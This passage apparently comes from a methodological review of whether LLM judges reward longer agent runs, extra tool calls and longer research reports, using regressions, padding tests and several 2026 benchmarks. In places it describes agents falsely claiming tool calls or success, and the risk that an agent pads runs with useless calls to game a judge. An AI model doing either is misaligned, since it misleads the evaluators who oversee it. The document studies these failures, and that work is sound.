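The task effect τ is a separate constant for each task, and it absorbs whatever raises or lowers the score of every run on that task. The agent effect α likewise absorbs whatever affects the scores of all of an agent's runs, such as a polished writing style. The remaining error is ε. Because of the task effects, the length coefficient depends on comparisons among runs of the same task. A task with one run, or with runs of identical length, contributes nothing to it.

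The coefficient λ, or length slope, is the change in score associated with a one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of length, among runs with the same outcome and after adjusting for task and agent. With the logarithm, a rise from 10 to 20 steps counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200. Doubling the length adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to its logarithm, so if scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.05, a run twice as long scores about 0.035 higher.

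*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent with written answers. To test whether model judges favour their own output, the study regressed the judges' scores on the average of three human ratings for 5,364 answers by nine models. As a check, it added a length term for each judge, measuring how far an answer's length lies from the average for its prompt, which resembles a comparison within tasks. Longer answers tended to get higher scores from the judges, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human ratings.

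That result shows that the judges did not favour length more than the human raters did. A preference for length shared by both would already be reflected in the human ratings, so it would not appear in the length term. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes such preferences are shared. Replacing the human ratings with outcomes verified by a test suite removes this problem.

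It brings another, because a test suite reduces quality to a single pass or fail. Two runs can both pass while one also handles cases that the tests omit, and two failures can be very different distances from success. Call this unmeasured quality Q. Suppose that the judge's score rises by θ for each unit of Q, and that Q rises by δ for each unit of log length among otherwise comparable runs. The regression then estimates approximately

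λ + θδ,

and not λ alone. If the judge gives 0.20 more to runs that handle the extra cases, and the share of such runs rises by 15 percentage points per unit of log length, the estimated slope is 0.03 for a judge with no length bias at all. The error can also go the other way. Long runs may leave a messier repository behind, and a judge that marked them down for the mess while rewarding their length could show a slope of zero.

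Task and agent effects don't remove this problem, because quality (Q) varies among one agent's runs on the same task. It helps to use more detailed outcome measures, such as the fraction of tests passed or results on extra tests that the agent never saw. Mistakes in the verified outcome cause the same problem, because they leave some real differences in quality uncontrolled, and the estimated effect of length can include those differences.

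### When raw scores fall but the judge favours length

An example shows why the equation has to include the verified outcome. An evaluator has 100 short runs, of which 60 truly succeed, and 100 long runs, of which 40 do. The judge passes 90% of the successes in both groups, along with 10% of the short failures and 30% of the long ones.

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 60 | 40 |
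| Successes that the judge passes | 54 | 36 |
| True failures | 40 | 60 |
| Failures that the judge passes | 4 | 18 |
| All runs that the judge passes | 58 | 54 |

The judge is three times as likely to pass a failed run when the run is long. This bias is not visible in the raw scores, which fall from 58% to 54% as length increases and could suggest a slight bias against long runs. Long runs fail more often, which lowers their scores, but the judge offsets most of that drop by passing more of the failures.

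The regression recovers the preference when an indicator for long runs replaces log length and task and agent effects are left out. Long and short runs don't differ among successes, but they differ by 20 points among failures. The regression weights the two groups equally here, so its length coefficient is +10 points. The coefficient on success is 70 points, and the success rate is 20 points lower for long runs, so the raw difference is −0.2 × 70 + 10 = −4 points. If the long runs were four times as long as the short ones, the slope on log length would be 0.10/ln 4, or about 0.07.

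A single coefficient of 10 points also hides that the whole effect comes from failures, which separate length slopes for successes and failures would show. The LB measure has the same sign as the regression coefficient. If an evaluator pairs successes with failures at random and counts equal verdicts as half right, the judge's accuracy is 90% when the success is the longer run and 80% when it is the shorter one.

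The judge's error rates also give a way to correct its pass rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard relation

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

where p is the share of runs that the judge passes, θ is now the true success rate, q₁ is the share of successes it passes and q₀ is the share of failures it rejects. Solving for θ gives (0.58 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 60% for the short runs and (0.54 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 40% for the long ones, which are the true rates.

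The correction works only with separate error rates for the two groups. Pooled over all 200 runs, the judge passes 22% of failures. Using that figure for both groups gives 53% and 47%, a gap of 6 points instead of the true 20. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem and notes that shared corrections can even produce comparisons with the wrong sign. That would happen in this example if the judge passed 40% of long failures. It would then pass 60 long runs and 58 short ones, and the pooled correction would wrongly keep the long group ahead.

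The long failures in the example might pass more often because they are closer to success than the short ones, rather than because they are longer. A padding test can help distinguish these explanations. The evaluator pads the 40 short failures to the length of the long ones and grades them again. If the pass rate climbs from 10% towards 30%, length is at least part of the reason. If it stays at 10%, the judge is probably responding to something else in the long failures, or to a kind of activity that the padding did not imitate.

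### How many runs are enough?

Two hundred runs are barely enough for the example. The 4-point difference in raw pass rates has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, so the raw comparison is uninformative. The 20-point difference among failures has a margin of about 15 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 points.

A padding test needs fewer runs for the same precision because it compares each run with a padded version of itself. The number needed depends on how often verdicts change. If 20% of pass/fail verdicts differ between the original and padded versions, mostly by chance, 100 runs give a margin of error of about 9 points. An evaluator needs roughly 620 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias, or about 310 if only 10% of verdicts differ. Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't rule out a low error rate. Mohammadi's step-checking judge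 raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still reached 3.6%.

Grading the same run repeatedly reduces chance variation in the verdict. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 repeats, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 repeats. That many may be worthwhile when a single verdict matters. Grading more runs is usually better for estimating an average bias, because extra repeats don't reduce the error that comes from differences between runs. Repeats also don't correct a judge's own bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that model judges scored essays consistently but erred in a direction particular to each judge, so repetition only made the wrong score more precise.

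Several runs on one task, or several padded copies of one run, also carry less information than the same number of unrelated runs. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. In a sample of 1,000 steps, allowing for similarity between steps from the same problem made the standard errors of their regressions 3 to 3.5 times as large, so for those estimates the sample carried only as much information as about 80 to 110 independent steps. Standard errors in a regression on agent runs should at least allow for similarity between runs of the same task.

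### Steps, tokens or words?

The length slope depends on how length is measured, even when the judge behaves the same way. In the earlier calculation for an agent's loop, going from 20 steps to 40 multiplied the agent's input tokens by 3.4 and the text the judge had to read by 1.8. Suppose a judge scores the 40-step run 0.05 higher than it deserves. The slope is then 0.07 per unit of log steps, 0.04 per unit of log tokens and 0.09 per unit of log text. Someone comparing the token slope with the text slope might think they came from two judges, one twice as biased as the other.

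When studying a judge's length bias, the best measure of length is usually the number of words or tokens in the text the judge receives, after any shortening. If software fits every trajectory into a fixed budget, a 40-step run and a 200-step run can be equally long for the judge, and the logged lengths would overstate the difference. Total token usage is better suited to questions about cost.

Counting steps and tool calls is useful when an evaluator suspects effort bias, provided the counting method is the same for every agent.

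Word count and step count usually rise together, so a regression that includes both may not be able to separate their effects. An evaluator can separate them by padding one set of copied runs with longer messages but no new steps, and another set with extra steps that have very short messages. If scores rise only in the second set, the judge is responding to activity rather than the amount of text.

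## Do judges reward runs with more steps and tool calls?

Two studies that address this question directly seem to disagree. One describes judges that gave credit for tool calls that did nothing for the task. The other found that a run's length had no effect on its score, and that runs in which the agent made a mistake and fixed it scored lower. Both could be right, because useless calls, length and recovered mistakes are different properties of a run. Judges also make more errors on long runs, and these errors can easily look like a preference for or against length.

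### Credit for useless tool calls

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of agent runs divided into four families. Both runs in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one.

| Family | Pairs | Most common faults in the worse run | Average tokens, better / worse run | Accuracy of 12 general-purpose judges |
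|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool irrelevance: no available tool can help | 275 | Claiming a tool call that never happened | 1,363 / 1,358 | 50–76% |
| Error recovery: a tool fails or returns nothing | 361 | Repeating the failed call unchanged | 4,545 / 4,462 | 52–75% |
| Complex planning: the request has several parts | 484 | Redundant calls, unfinished work | 3,520 / 3,554 | 36–85% |
| Safety refusal: the agent may need to refuse | 51 | Complying with an unsafe request | 1,219 / 2,233 | 41–85% |

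The planning row combines four subsets, and its accuracy range runs from the lowest result on any subset to the highest.

About 70% of the runs are unedited attempts by various models, and the rest contain planted faults. Model judges (Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored each run from 1 to 5 against a rubric for its family. Wang and colleagues paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones, and kept a pair only if a further comparison by a model also favored the higher-scoring run. They then tested twelve general-purpose language models and nine reward models as graders. Graders that compare two runs saw each pair in both orders. The best grader, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

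Wang and colleagues describe an "effort bias" among the judges' mistakes. When no tool could help, judges often favoured agents that made unnecessary calls over agents that answered directly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a learned rule of thumb that more tool use means more help, and warn that an agent could exploit it by padding its run with irrelevant calls. In the error-recovery pairs, judges tended to credit any retry, even an exact repeat of the failed call. In planning tasks where the user changed the request partway through, weaker judges also often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan.

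This qualitative error analysis gives no rate for the effort bias, and one can't be derived from the accuracy figures. On the tool-irrelevance pairs, the general-purpose judges' accuracy ranged from 50.45% for Llama-3.2-8B to 75.55% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 69.73%. But the most common fault in the worse runs of these pairs is a claim to have used a tool that the agent never called. The runs are also very short, with a median of two turns, which leaves room for little more than a request and a reply. The worse run in many of these pairs therefore probably contains no tool call. A judge that prefers such a run is accepting a false claim of tool use rather than rewarding useless activity.

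The finding also doesn't show how total length affects judges. In the tool-irrelevance family, the better runs average 1,363 tokens and the worse runs 1,358, including about 1,000 tokens of tool descriptions that both share. Without those descriptions, the averages are roughly 360 and 355. Wang and colleagues balanced length when they assembled the pairs so that judges could not use it as a shortcut. If judges favoured unnecessary calls here, they were responding to the calls rather than to more text.

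Only the safety family has a large difference in length, with worse runs almost twice as long as better ones. A judge that favoured longer runs would score poorly on these pairs, and one model, Qwen3-30B, scored below chance at 41%. GPT-5 scored 85%. However, the family has only 51 pairs. The main fault in the longer runs is also unsafe compliance, so a low score may reflect a preference for agents that comply rather than for longer runs.

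The error-recovery family comes closer to testing effort bias, because the most common fault in its worse runs is an unchanged retry. A judge that reliably preferred futile retries to real fixes would score well below 50%, but ten of the twelve general-purpose judges scored between 66% and 75%. Favoring futile retries could explain some of their mistakes, but it evidently didn't decide most comparisons.

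Plan-RewardBench may also understate the bias. Models supplied the labels, and the final check removed pairs on which a model disagreed with the label. If Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 share the effort bias, some of the pairs that would show it most clearly have the wrong label or are missing. Wang and colleagues had two people compare 291 of the pairs. The two agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but that doesn't measure how well they agreed with the labels.

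Measuring how often judges reward unnecessary calls would require pairs of runs that are identical except that one has an unnecessary call. KC's step-padding test has nearly this design, but KC has published results only for written answers.

### The penalty for recovered errors

TrajBias (He) has the controlled edits that Plan-RewardBench mostly lacks. It contains 2,400 altered pairs of coding-agent runs, covering five kinds of bias. Its seven judges each come from a different model family and include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest effect on their scores was a penalty for errors the agent had recovered from, with a Cliff's delta of up to 0.85.

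Cliff's delta measures how consistently one group of scores exceeds another:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y).

Here X can stand for the score of a randomly chosen run without the error, and Y for that of one with a recovered error. The statistic is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 1 if every run in the first group outscores every run in the second. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.85 means that the run without the error scores higher in 92.5% of random pairings and lower in 7.5%. The statistic doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a judge that gave 9.0 to every clean run and 8.9 to every recovered one would have a delta of 1. The largest delta that He reports is 0.85, so the penalty was less consistent elsewhere.

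A recovery penalty can lower the scores of long runs even if the judge does not consider length. Suppose an agent needs 10 steps to finish a task without mistakes, and each mistake adds four steps to read the error, find the cause, fix it and try again. The judge gives a clean run 0.9 and deducts 0.1 for each mistake the agent recovers from.

| Recovered mistakes | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.9 |
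| 1 | 14 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.7 |

The score falls by 0.025 per step, although the judge doesn't use the number of steps. Controlling for the verified outcome doesn't remove the pattern, because all three runs succeed. Adding the number of recovered mistakes to the regression would help only if some runs were long for other reasons. In this table, steps and mistakes are perfectly correlated, so no regression could separate their effects.

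The same mechanism can hide a preference for length. If the judge also added 0.025 for every extra step, all three runs would score 0.9, and an evaluator would see no relation between length and score. In another of the TrajBias tests, information about the outcome biased some of the judges' process ratings upward and others downward, and the effects cancelled in the average. Likewise, the average effect of length could be zero because judges reward it in some runs and penalize it in others.

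He's summary does not describe how the edits changed the runs, so it is unclear how much the null result on length rules out. The summary also gives no margin of error for the length effect. The result is good evidence that these judges had no large preference for whatever kind of length He added, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

The recovery penalty is a bias if the score measures only the final code. If the score measures the quality of the process, a run that avoids a mistake may deserve a higher score than one that repairs it. Wang and colleagues' rubric for error recovery, by contrast, gives its top score, labelled "Heroic", to an agent that diagnoses most of its setbacks and recovers from them. The tools in that family fail by design, so a setback need not be the agent's fault.

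This also explains how judges can penalise recovery in one study and credit futile retries in the other. The error-recovery pairs in Plan-RewardBench compare two responses to a setback, while the penalty in He's study applies to runs that contain an error and a recovery. A judge that gave 9 to a run with no errors and 6 to any run with an error and a retry would penalise recovery and also fail to distinguish a sensible fix from a repeated mistake.

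### Step-by-step grading

Some judges grade each step separately, which gives long runs more chances to lose marks. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had model judges look for errors in each step of customer-service and data-science runs. Human annotators checked 1,131 of the flagged errors and decided that 287 (25%) should not have been flagged. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this rate fell from 41% at the low reasoning setting to 16% at the high one.

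False alarms add up over a long run. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, a flawless run of 10 steps has an 82% chance of receiving no flags, compared with 45% for one of 40 steps. A grading rule that deducts marks for every flag, or fails a run with any flag, would therefore mark down long runs more than short ones, even if the judge treated every step alike.

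The judge's instructions can make the penalty larger. Pisupati and colleagues told their judges to report any inefficient or unnecessary step, such as needlessly repeating an action. A judge that follows this instruction should mark down padding. It may also mark down useful exploration, because each judge was given only the steps up to the one it was grading, which don't show whether a search helped later.

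Pisupati and colleagues write that length bias "is not a concern" in their customer-service data because the two agents took similar numbers of steps. This similarity suggests that length doesn't explain the difference in how often judges flagged the two agents, but it doesn't show whether judges respond to length. Judges could still favor or penalize longer runs from both agents.

### Preference or confusion?

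A judge can also get long runs wrong because it loses track of what happened. To tell this apart from a preference for long runs, an evaluator needs separate pass rates for runs that truly succeeded and runs that failed. The following table uses invented numbers.

| | Successes passed | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 85% | 20% |
| Long runs, if the judge favours length | 95% | 35% |
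| Long runs, if the judge dislikes length | 70% | 10% |
| Long runs, if the judge is confused | 60% | 45% |

A preference for longer or shorter runs moves a judge's pass rates for successful and failed runs in the same direction. Confusion brings the two rates closer together, because the judge is less able to tell success from failure. A judge may show both effects. Published results often give only one of the two rates, or a single accuracy figure that combines them.

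Wang and colleagues report that graders' accuracy stayed fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several graders did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for general-purpose judges, which read both runs at once, and more gradually for reward models that score one run at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest that putting two runs into one prompt doubles what the judge has to keep track of.

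The results beyond 32,000 tokens probably come from few pairs. The longest single run in Plan-RewardBench has 29,622 tokens, so a pair can exceed 32,000 only if the count includes both runs. Even in the subset with the longest runs on average, a typical pair totals about 13,000. Scores below 50% are hard to explain by confusion alone. A judge that guessed would score about 50%, and so would one that always chose the first run, since each pair appears in both orders. A lower score means either that the judge systematically preferred the worse run or that the sample was too small to be reliable.

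The pattern is different when runs are grouped by number of turns. The general-purpose judges scored 60.2% on runs of 1 to 5 turns, 71.8% on runs of 16 to 20 turns and 65.8% on runs of 31 or more. The reward models that give a single score fell to 52.0% in the longest group. But part of the difference between groups reflects the type of task, because the task families are spread unevenly across them. The shortest runs come largely from the tool-irrelevance family.

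The evidence from step-level grading is more consistent. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), judges rate individual steps of tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points on individual steps and by 10.8 to 21.7 points on finding the first error. The second drop is larger partly because a judge must rate every step up to the first error correctly to find it. If a judge is right about each step 90% of the time, independently, it will find a first error at step 5 59% of the time, but one at step 15 only 21% of the time. This doesn't explain the drop in accuracy on individual steps, which suggests that long runs are harder to judge.

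*AgentProcessBench* also shows why extra steps are difficult to grade. Its scale gives +1 to an exhaustive search that the task requires, 0 to acceptable exploration and −1 to redundant attempts. The judges had trouble telling these apart, and all three can look much the same in a record of the run. A judge that confuses them will sometimes reward redundant attempts or penalise a search that the task required.

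### Do errors on long runs lean towards passing or failing?

Lù and colleagues' AgentRewardBench provides expert labels for testing this on web-browsing agents. They compared 12 model judges with the experts, and none reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge passed had actually failed. A judge based on GPT-4o mostly overestimated the agents' success rates. The judges also missed a good deal of wasted activity. One based on GPT-4o mini recognised only 17% to 59% of the runs in which experts saw the agent repeating itself in a loop, so it couldn't mark the others down for looping.

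Those figures cover runs of all lengths. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) also breaks the results down by run length for three of the judges. In this breakdown, when the judges err on successful runs, they tend to mark them as failed.

| Judge | Successes recognised, shortest third of runs | Successes recognised, longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER, an earlier evaluator for web agents | 84% | 18% |
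| GPT-4o | 88% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 48% |

These drops are very large, but Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the earlier analysis that produced them, and they say explicitly that it doesn't show that length alone is the cause. The longest third includes runs that hit a limit on the number of steps. An agent may have finished such a task without saying so, which would make its success harder to recognise. Successful long runs may also come from harder tasks. And the breakdown gives no matching figures for failed runs, so the judges could be having trouble following long runs, marking them down for their length, or marking them down for the detours they contain.

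Whatever the cause, agents that take longer routes lose out. Ameur and colleagues derive the error that results when an evaluator corrects every agent's pass rate with the same average error rates. If the judge rejects failed runs equally well for every agent, the error for agent a is

θ(s_a − s₀) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1),

where θ is the agent's true success rate, s_a is the share of its successes that the judge recognises, s₀ is the average share used in the correction, and t₀ is the share of failures that the judge rejects. Take an agent that succeeds on 40% of tasks, with s_a = 0.50, s₀ = 0.70 and t₀ = 0.80. The error is 0.4 × (−0.20)/0.50 = −0.16, so the "corrected" success rate is 24%. In the web-agent data, the reported errors ranged from +9.7 to −18.6 percentage points.

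Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments makes the judge more consistent, but here it also widens the gap between short and long runs. If a judge has a 36% chance of recognising each long success, the chance falls to 30% when three independent verdicts decide by majority. For a short success, the chance rises from 88% to 96%.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer study, suggests that judges lean towards passing runs. It tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by agents that operate web browsers, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges wrongly passed failed runs three times as often as they wrongly failed successful ones, and the strongest judges did so about twice as often. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task.

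Sun and colleagues examined length on a separate desktop benchmark, OSWorld, using the verdicts of eight judges. Accuracy was 76% on shorter runs and 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, while what they call the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. That rise doesn't necessarily mean the judges became more lenient, because the reported numbers are consistent only if the rate is a share of all runs, not of failed runs. They report that wrongful passes make up 88% of the errors. With errors on 24% of shorter runs and 43% of longer ones, wrongful passes would make up about 21% of all shorter runs and 38% of all longer ones, close to the reported rates.

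That matters because long runs fail more often, which gives the judge more failed runs to pass by mistake. If the share of failures rose from 33% to 62%, a judge that wrongly passed 60% of failures at every length would produce rates of 20% and 37%. Sun and colleagues don't give these shares for OSWorld, though in their own data failed runs are markedly longer than successful ones. The mix of successes and failures can hide a change in the judge or look like one, as in the earlier example where raw pass rates fell from 58% to 54%.

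The two studies are therefore compatible. Suppose that 50 of 100 short runs succeed, but only 10 of 100 long ones. A judge recognises 88% of the short successes and 40% of the long ones, and it passes 20% of failures at either length. It wrongly fails 6 runs in each group, and wrongly passes 10 short runs and 18 long ones. Most errors on long runs are undeserved passes, even though the judge recognises a much smaller share of long successes and passes failures at the same rate. The undeserved passes matter most to an evaluator who wants to know what a pass on a long run is worth, while the unrecognised successes matter most to a developer whose agent takes many steps to succeed.

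Sun and colleagues attribute the errors on long runs to missing evidence, since their judges see the text of every step but only the last five screenshots. Their other tests give this explanation limited support. Varying the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 had no consistent effect on accuracy in the main benchmark, though they did not test long runs separately. Removing the agent's account of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots. A judge that relies this much on the agent's account will tend to pass a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success, whether the run is long or short.

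### Which differences in design could reconcile the results?

The rubric is probably the most important difference between the studies, because the rubrics differ on whether an extra call counts as useless. Wang and colleagues' rubric takes marks off an agent that calls a tool when a direct answer would do. Sun and colleagues tell their judges to fail an agent that answers from memory, even correctly, if it should have checked the fact in the environment. A judge that gives an agent credit for looking up something it already knows would therefore be showing effort bias in the first study, but might be following its instructions in the second. Models trained or prompted to value verification might also value it on tasks where no tool can help, which would produce the pattern Wang and colleagues describe.

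Instructions about wasted steps also differ. Pisupati and colleagues tell judges to flag them, while Sun and colleagues say that detours, retries and loops do not by themselves make a run a failure. Despite this second instruction, Sun and colleagues found that judges sometimes failed successful runs because they mistook detours or redundant steps for failure. When the rubric included efficiency as a separate criterion, the judges could recognise some of the waste. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 71.4% on a measure where a judge that always gives the same rating scores 50%. A judge might therefore notice a useless call and still give the run full marks for success.

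The result can change completely depending on how much of the run the judge sees and how closely it is told to look. Mohammadi's judge could not detect four types of fault from the request and reply alone, but the same model caught every fault of those types when told to check each step. A judge that skims a long record may give credit for visible activity that it would recognise as useless on closer reading. This could explain some of the difference between effort bias and He's null result, but only if He's judges read the runs more carefully than Wang and colleagues' did, and there is no direct evidence that they did.

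The grading format may matter too. Wang and colleagues' general-purpose judges compared two runs, so an unnecessary call could decide a close comparison. The judges in He's study gave scores, and rounding to a whole number might erase any small credit for an extra call. Wang and colleagues suspect the opposite, that judges are more prone to favour verbosity when they score one run alone, but they tested the general-purpose judges only on pairs.

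Differences between models are a less likely explanation, because both studies used versions of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, along with closely related models from OpenAI and Google. The tasks differ more. In a coding run, the judge often has test results, which are better evidence than the amount of activity. In a conversation where no tool applies, a tool call may be the only visible sign that the agent checked anything.

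An experiment that varied these conditions on the same set of runs could show which of them matter. Ameur and colleagues have preregistered part of such an experiment but have not yet carried it out. Their paired test would change how a run appears to the judge without changing the run itself.

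## Do judges reward longer research reports?

Research agents search the web, read what they find and write reports that can run to thousands of words. Three benchmarks have checked whether longer reports score higher. Two found that they do, and one found almost no relationship. One of the three also padded some reports with useless text, and the judges gave no detectable credit for it. But that experiment was small and left out the kind of padding most likely to raise scores.

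Agents differ greatly in how much they write. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), Perplexity's reports averaged about 1,245 tokens and Gemini's more than 9,000, so even a modest length bias could affect which agent ranks higher. This bias is hard to measure because an open-ended report has no test suite, and without a verified outcome, a regression can't separate a judge's preference for length from credit for better work.

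### How RubricAtlas scores a report

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Plan-RewardBench team) provides the best evidence because it measures both the association between length and score and the effect of padding. The researchers sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports written by human analysts into 99 types and identified the questions that reports of each type keep addressing. For oil and gas producers, one question is which verifiable capabilities give a firm an advantage over its peers, and whether that advantage can last. Each question has yes-or-no checkpoints, such as whether the report names specific peers and whether it gives comparable figures for them.

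A report's score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of checkpoints it passes. Questions count double if only a minority of the analysts' reports address them. The score measures whether the required analysis is present, not whether it is correct.

Ten models worked as agents with the same tools and instructions, and each wrote one report per task. One of the 990 runs failed, so comparisons between agents use the 98 tasks that all ten completed. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, graded every report separately. Each judge first picked out the passages relevant to each question, then used those passages to decide the checkpoints, citing a passage for every yes. The two judges agreed on 85.4% of checkpoints.

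### The length slope and the padding test

Longer reports scored higher under both judges. A one-unit rise in log length, or about 2.7 times the text, predicted 9.2 more points from DeepSeek and 5.7 more from GPT-6-luna. For DeepSeek, 40% more text predicts 3.1 more points (9.2 × ln 1.4), and twice the text predicts 6.4 more (9.2 × ln 2). A typical report has about 82 checkpoints, so 3.1 points is equivalent to passing two or three more of them.

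Longer reports probably deserve some of this credit. The analysts' own longer reports also covered more of the questions for their type, with 63% covered in the longest third and 50% in the shortest.

To test for bias, Wang and colleagues took 30 reports, from ten tasks and three agents, and added either irrelevant text on another kind of research or duplicated paragraphs. They compared the change in score with the change when the same judge regraded the unaltered report.

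| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Length slope, in points per log unit (standard error) | 9.2 (1.7) | 5.7 (1.3) |
| Gain the slope predicts for 40% more text | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Measured effect of 40% irrelevant text (95% interval) | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Measured effect of duplicated text (95% interval) | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

DeepSeek scored the unaltered reports 2.5 points lower when it regraded them, so comparing the padded reports' scores with the original grades would have suggested that padding slightly lowers scores.

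None of the four effects differs detectably from zero, but the intervals are wide. For irrelevant text, both judges' intervals include the full gain the slope predicts. DeepSeek's interval for duplicated text stops at 2.5, below the predicted 3.1, although the slope's margin of error allows a prediction as low as 2.0. The experiment rules out gains of more than about 3 points, but not smaller ones. Narrowing the intervals to one point either way would take about four times as many reports.

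Both kinds of padding are also easy for this grading system to resist. Irrelevant passages should rarely get through the first stage, so they may never affect the checkpoint decisions. A duplicated paragraph can get through, but it only repeats evidence the judge already has. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on-topic padding, such as paragraphs that discuss a firm's competitors at length without comparing them.

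Such text could raise scores even if the judge has no preference for length. Suppose a checkpoint should fail, but the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each on-topic passage as satisfying it. If these errors are independent, the checkpoint has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% chance of passing with 20 such passages and a 33% chance with 40. In a report where 40 of 100 checkpoints should fail, going from 20 passages to 40 would add about 6 points. These numbers are invented, but they show that a very low error rate per passage could produce a slope as steep as DeepSeek's.

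The deletion test shows more clearly that the scores depend on content. When Wang and colleagues removed every passage that answered one question, the average score on that question (on a scale of 0 to 1) fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek as the judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT-6-luna. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted text changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges regraded an unaltered report.

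This doesn't rule out a length bias, because deleting the answer to one question doesn't shorten a report much. If the deletion removed a tenth of the text, DeepSeek's slope would predict a drop of only about 1 point out of 100, or 0.01 on the scale used for single questions, which the test could not have detected.

### Why do the two judges have different slopes?

DeepSeek and GPT-6-luna read the same reports and applied the same checkpoints, so differences in the reports can't explain why DeepSeek's slope is 9.2 and GPT-6-luna's is 5.7. Across the ten agents, DeepSeek's score minus GPT-6-luna's has a correlation of 0.82 with the average logarithm of report length. DeepSeek was relatively generous to Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the longest reports, and relatively harsh on Kimi-K3, which wrote the shortest.

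DeepSeek may give long reports too much credit, or GPT-6-luna may give them too little. GPT-6-luna may also be worse at telling satisfied checkpoints from unsatisfied ones, which would shrink all score differences between reports, including deserved ones. GPT-6-luna's scores for the ten agents do span a narrower range than DeepSeek's (8.4 points against 10.1), but the two judges' slopes differ by a larger proportion.

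Human labels could help decide between these explanations. The study's first author judged 300 checkpoints without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with DeepSeek on 74% and with GPT-6-luna on 72%. The sample deliberately included many checkpoints on which the judges disagreed, and it is too small to compare long and short reports precisely.

### Does adjusting for length change the rankings?

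Claude ranks first under both judges, before and after a regression adjustment for length. With DeepSeek as the judge, the adjustment reverses the order of 6 of the 45 pairs of agents, and Mimo-V2.6-Pro replaces GLM-5.3 in second place. With GPT-6-luna as the judge, it reverses 3 pairs.

Wang and colleagues got different results when they compared only reports of similar length, using 1,607 pairs of reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other. GLM won 60% of its comparisons, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro 54% and Claude 52%, although the differences among the three are within the margin of error. The regression uses every report but assumes that each proportional increase in length changes the score by the same number of points. Matching avoids that assumption but excludes pairs in which one agent wrote far more than the other. Win rates also don't measure the size of each win.

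Neither result gives the correct ranking with length bias removed. If Claude's reports are longer because they contain more of the required analysis, adjusting for length removes credit that Claude earned. The adjustment is fair only to the extent that the slope reflects bias, which the padding test could not establish.

### Searches and page reads

Agents that did more research on a task also tended to score higher. Claude averaged 53 searches and 50 page reads per report, while Gemini-3.8-Flash averaged 13 and 5. Within tasks, the correlation between score and the log of the number of searches was 0.26 with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.18 with GPT-6-luna. For the log of the number of page reads, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.16.

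After adjustment for agent and task, page reads had a small association with score. With DeepSeek as judge, the coefficient was 1.2 points per log unit (standard error 0.55), so twice as many page reads went with a score about 0.8 points higher. Adding report length to the regression lowered this coefficient to 1.0, while length itself had a coefficient of 8.6. The coefficients for page reads with GPT-6-luna as judge (0.3) and for searches with DeepSeek as judge (1.1) were both indistinguishable from zero.

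The judges read only the finished report and had no record of the searches, so this can't be effort bias of the kind described for tool-using agents. If reading more pages raised an agent's scores, it did so by changing what the agent wrote.

### Why did DEER find almost no correlation?

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared length and score for 800 reports that 16 systems wrote on 50 expert-level tasks. The judge, GPT-5.2, scored each report from 1 to 10 on 101 fixed rubric items, with guidance from a human expert for each task. The correlation between word count and average score was −0.02. The rank correlation, which measures whether longer reports tend to rank higher without assuming the relationship is linear, was 0.10.

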